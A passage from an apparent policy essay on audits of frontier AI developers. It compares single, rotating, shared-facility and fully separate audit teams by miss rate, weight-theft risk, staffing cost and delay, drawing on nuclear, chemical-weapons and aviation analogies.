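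Shirking would have to be severe to cancel the benefit of three independent audit teams. If one team's alarm is enough to flag a violation, each team's miss rate would have to rise from 20% to about 58% before the three together missed as many violations as one diligent team. If the teams' misses had a correlation of 0.4, which could happen if they shared tools or evidence, a rise to about 40% would be enough. Seeded faults offer some protection, because they give each team its own score. Bunn suggested something similar for nuclear sites, using mock attacks to test how the size of a guard force affects its performance. He wanted people outside the guard force to design the exercises, because guards would be unlikely to take seriously the idea that they might shirk.

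### Specialists, secrets and delay

Sagan's argument applies most clearly to secrets. Any one of three teams can leak a secret, even though all three must miss a violation for it to go undetected. Suppose each team keeps its own copy of a model's weights, and each copy has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year. With three teams, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is about 3%. If the weights could help a thief carry out serious attacks, the added risk may outweigh the benefit of more audits.

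Auditors can reduce the risk by limiting who sees what. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. But if every team reads summaries from the same AI model, they will all miss whatever it leaves out. Bunn's two-person rule would help prevent theft, because nobody could handle the weights alone.

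Separate secure facilities would be expensive because each would need guards and enough computing hardware to run the largest models. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, the weights of the most powerful models can take up several terabytes of memory, and current secure computing systems are typically not practical at that scale. One speaker at the workshop described ways to run an audit without the developer sharing its model or the auditors sharing their tests. This would remove the need for three copies of the weights, but a flaw in the system the teams shared could affect all of them.

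Finding enough specialists may be harder than paying for buildings. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers at frontier AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. They give no source for these figures, and the two groups do different jobs, but even the lowest figure for engineers is almost four times the highest for inspectors. They also say the OPCW already loses expertise because it limits its inspectors to seven years of service.

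Paying more would solve only part of this problem. Three teams of eight people, each paid $500,000 a year, would cost $12 million annually, or 2.4% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold in the Illinois act. Larger developers could easily afford that. But if Amodo's head is right that only about 15 engineers worldwide work full time on this kind of verification technology, there are too few to fill even those 24 places. Some of the work needs other skills, such as interviewing, so the shortage would be worst in the technical teams.

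Hiring in a hurry can also lower standards. Bunn cites interviews with guards at some American nuclear power plants after the plants were ordered to tighten security following the 2001 attacks. The interviews suggested that guards were overtired, that background checks and training had suffered, and that pay had come under pressure. An AI regulator that suddenly required three teams for every developer might get three weak teams, and one of them might include a spy.

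Delay is another drawback, because an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks when a company changes its systems. If each team has an 80% chance of finishing on time, there is only a 51% chance that all three will. The organiser should set a deadline, open the reports that have arrived and record any missing report as missing, not as favourable. Inspections also interrupt other people's work. Norman observes that dedicated workers defeat security measures that get in their way, for example by propping open locked doors. Staff at a data centre might similarly bypass a monitoring device that keeps stopping their jobs, without intending to hide anything.

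### Cheaper arrangements

Because there are so few specialists, most regulators would have to consider arrangements that fall short of three fully separate teams. The table assumes that each team has the same 20% miss rate, that an alarm from any team counts as a detection, and that the teams' errors are independent except where they share a facility.

| Arrangement | Violations missed | Further assumption |
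|---|---|---|
| One team | 20% | None |
| One team, with a re-check team that repeats a random 20% of the work | 16.8% | The re-check finds 80% of what the first team missed in that part |
| One team at a time, replaced every year | 20% after one year, 4% after two, 0.8% after three | The violation continues, and each new team examines it afresh |
| Three teams that analyse separately but share a secure facility | 5.8% | The facility hides 5% of violations from everyone, and each team misses 20% of the rest |
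| Two fully separate teams with different methods | 4% | Each method can detect every kind of violation |
| Three fully separate teams | 0.8% | Each team can detect every kind of violation |

These figures are useful for comparing the arrangements but do not predict how real audits would perform. Downer notes that aviation regulators rely much more on the record of earlier aircraft than on calculations about backups. AI auditors do not yet have such a record.

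A second team with a different method seems the best first addition. In this example, two fully separate teams employ fewer people than three that share a facility, and they do better unless the facility hides less than about 3.2% of violations. But a shared facility needs only one copy of the weights, so it may be the better choice when theft is the main danger.

A small re-check team finds few extra violations directly, because it repeats only a fifth of the work. It mainly helps by giving the first team a reason to do all of the work properly, since the first team does not know which fifth will be repeated.

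Rotating teams costs little more than using a single team, and it makes it likely that somebody will eventually notice a long-running violation. It is much less useful for a model that the company will replace within months. Each new team also has to learn the company's systems. Rotation is also not enough if the company keeps choosing and paying the auditor, as Gujarat's experience before the trial showed.

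Separating people can help even when they share a building and follow the same procedures. Downer describes an airliner on which the same maintenance staff had refitted the oil lines on all three engines without the seals that prevent leaks. For twin-engined aircraft on long ocean flights, airlines must have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine. An AI regulator could, at little cost, similarly require two specialists from one firm to each analyse the most important evidence and submit their conclusions before talking to each other. They would still share an employer and tools, so this would protect better against a careless mistake than against pressure to please the client.
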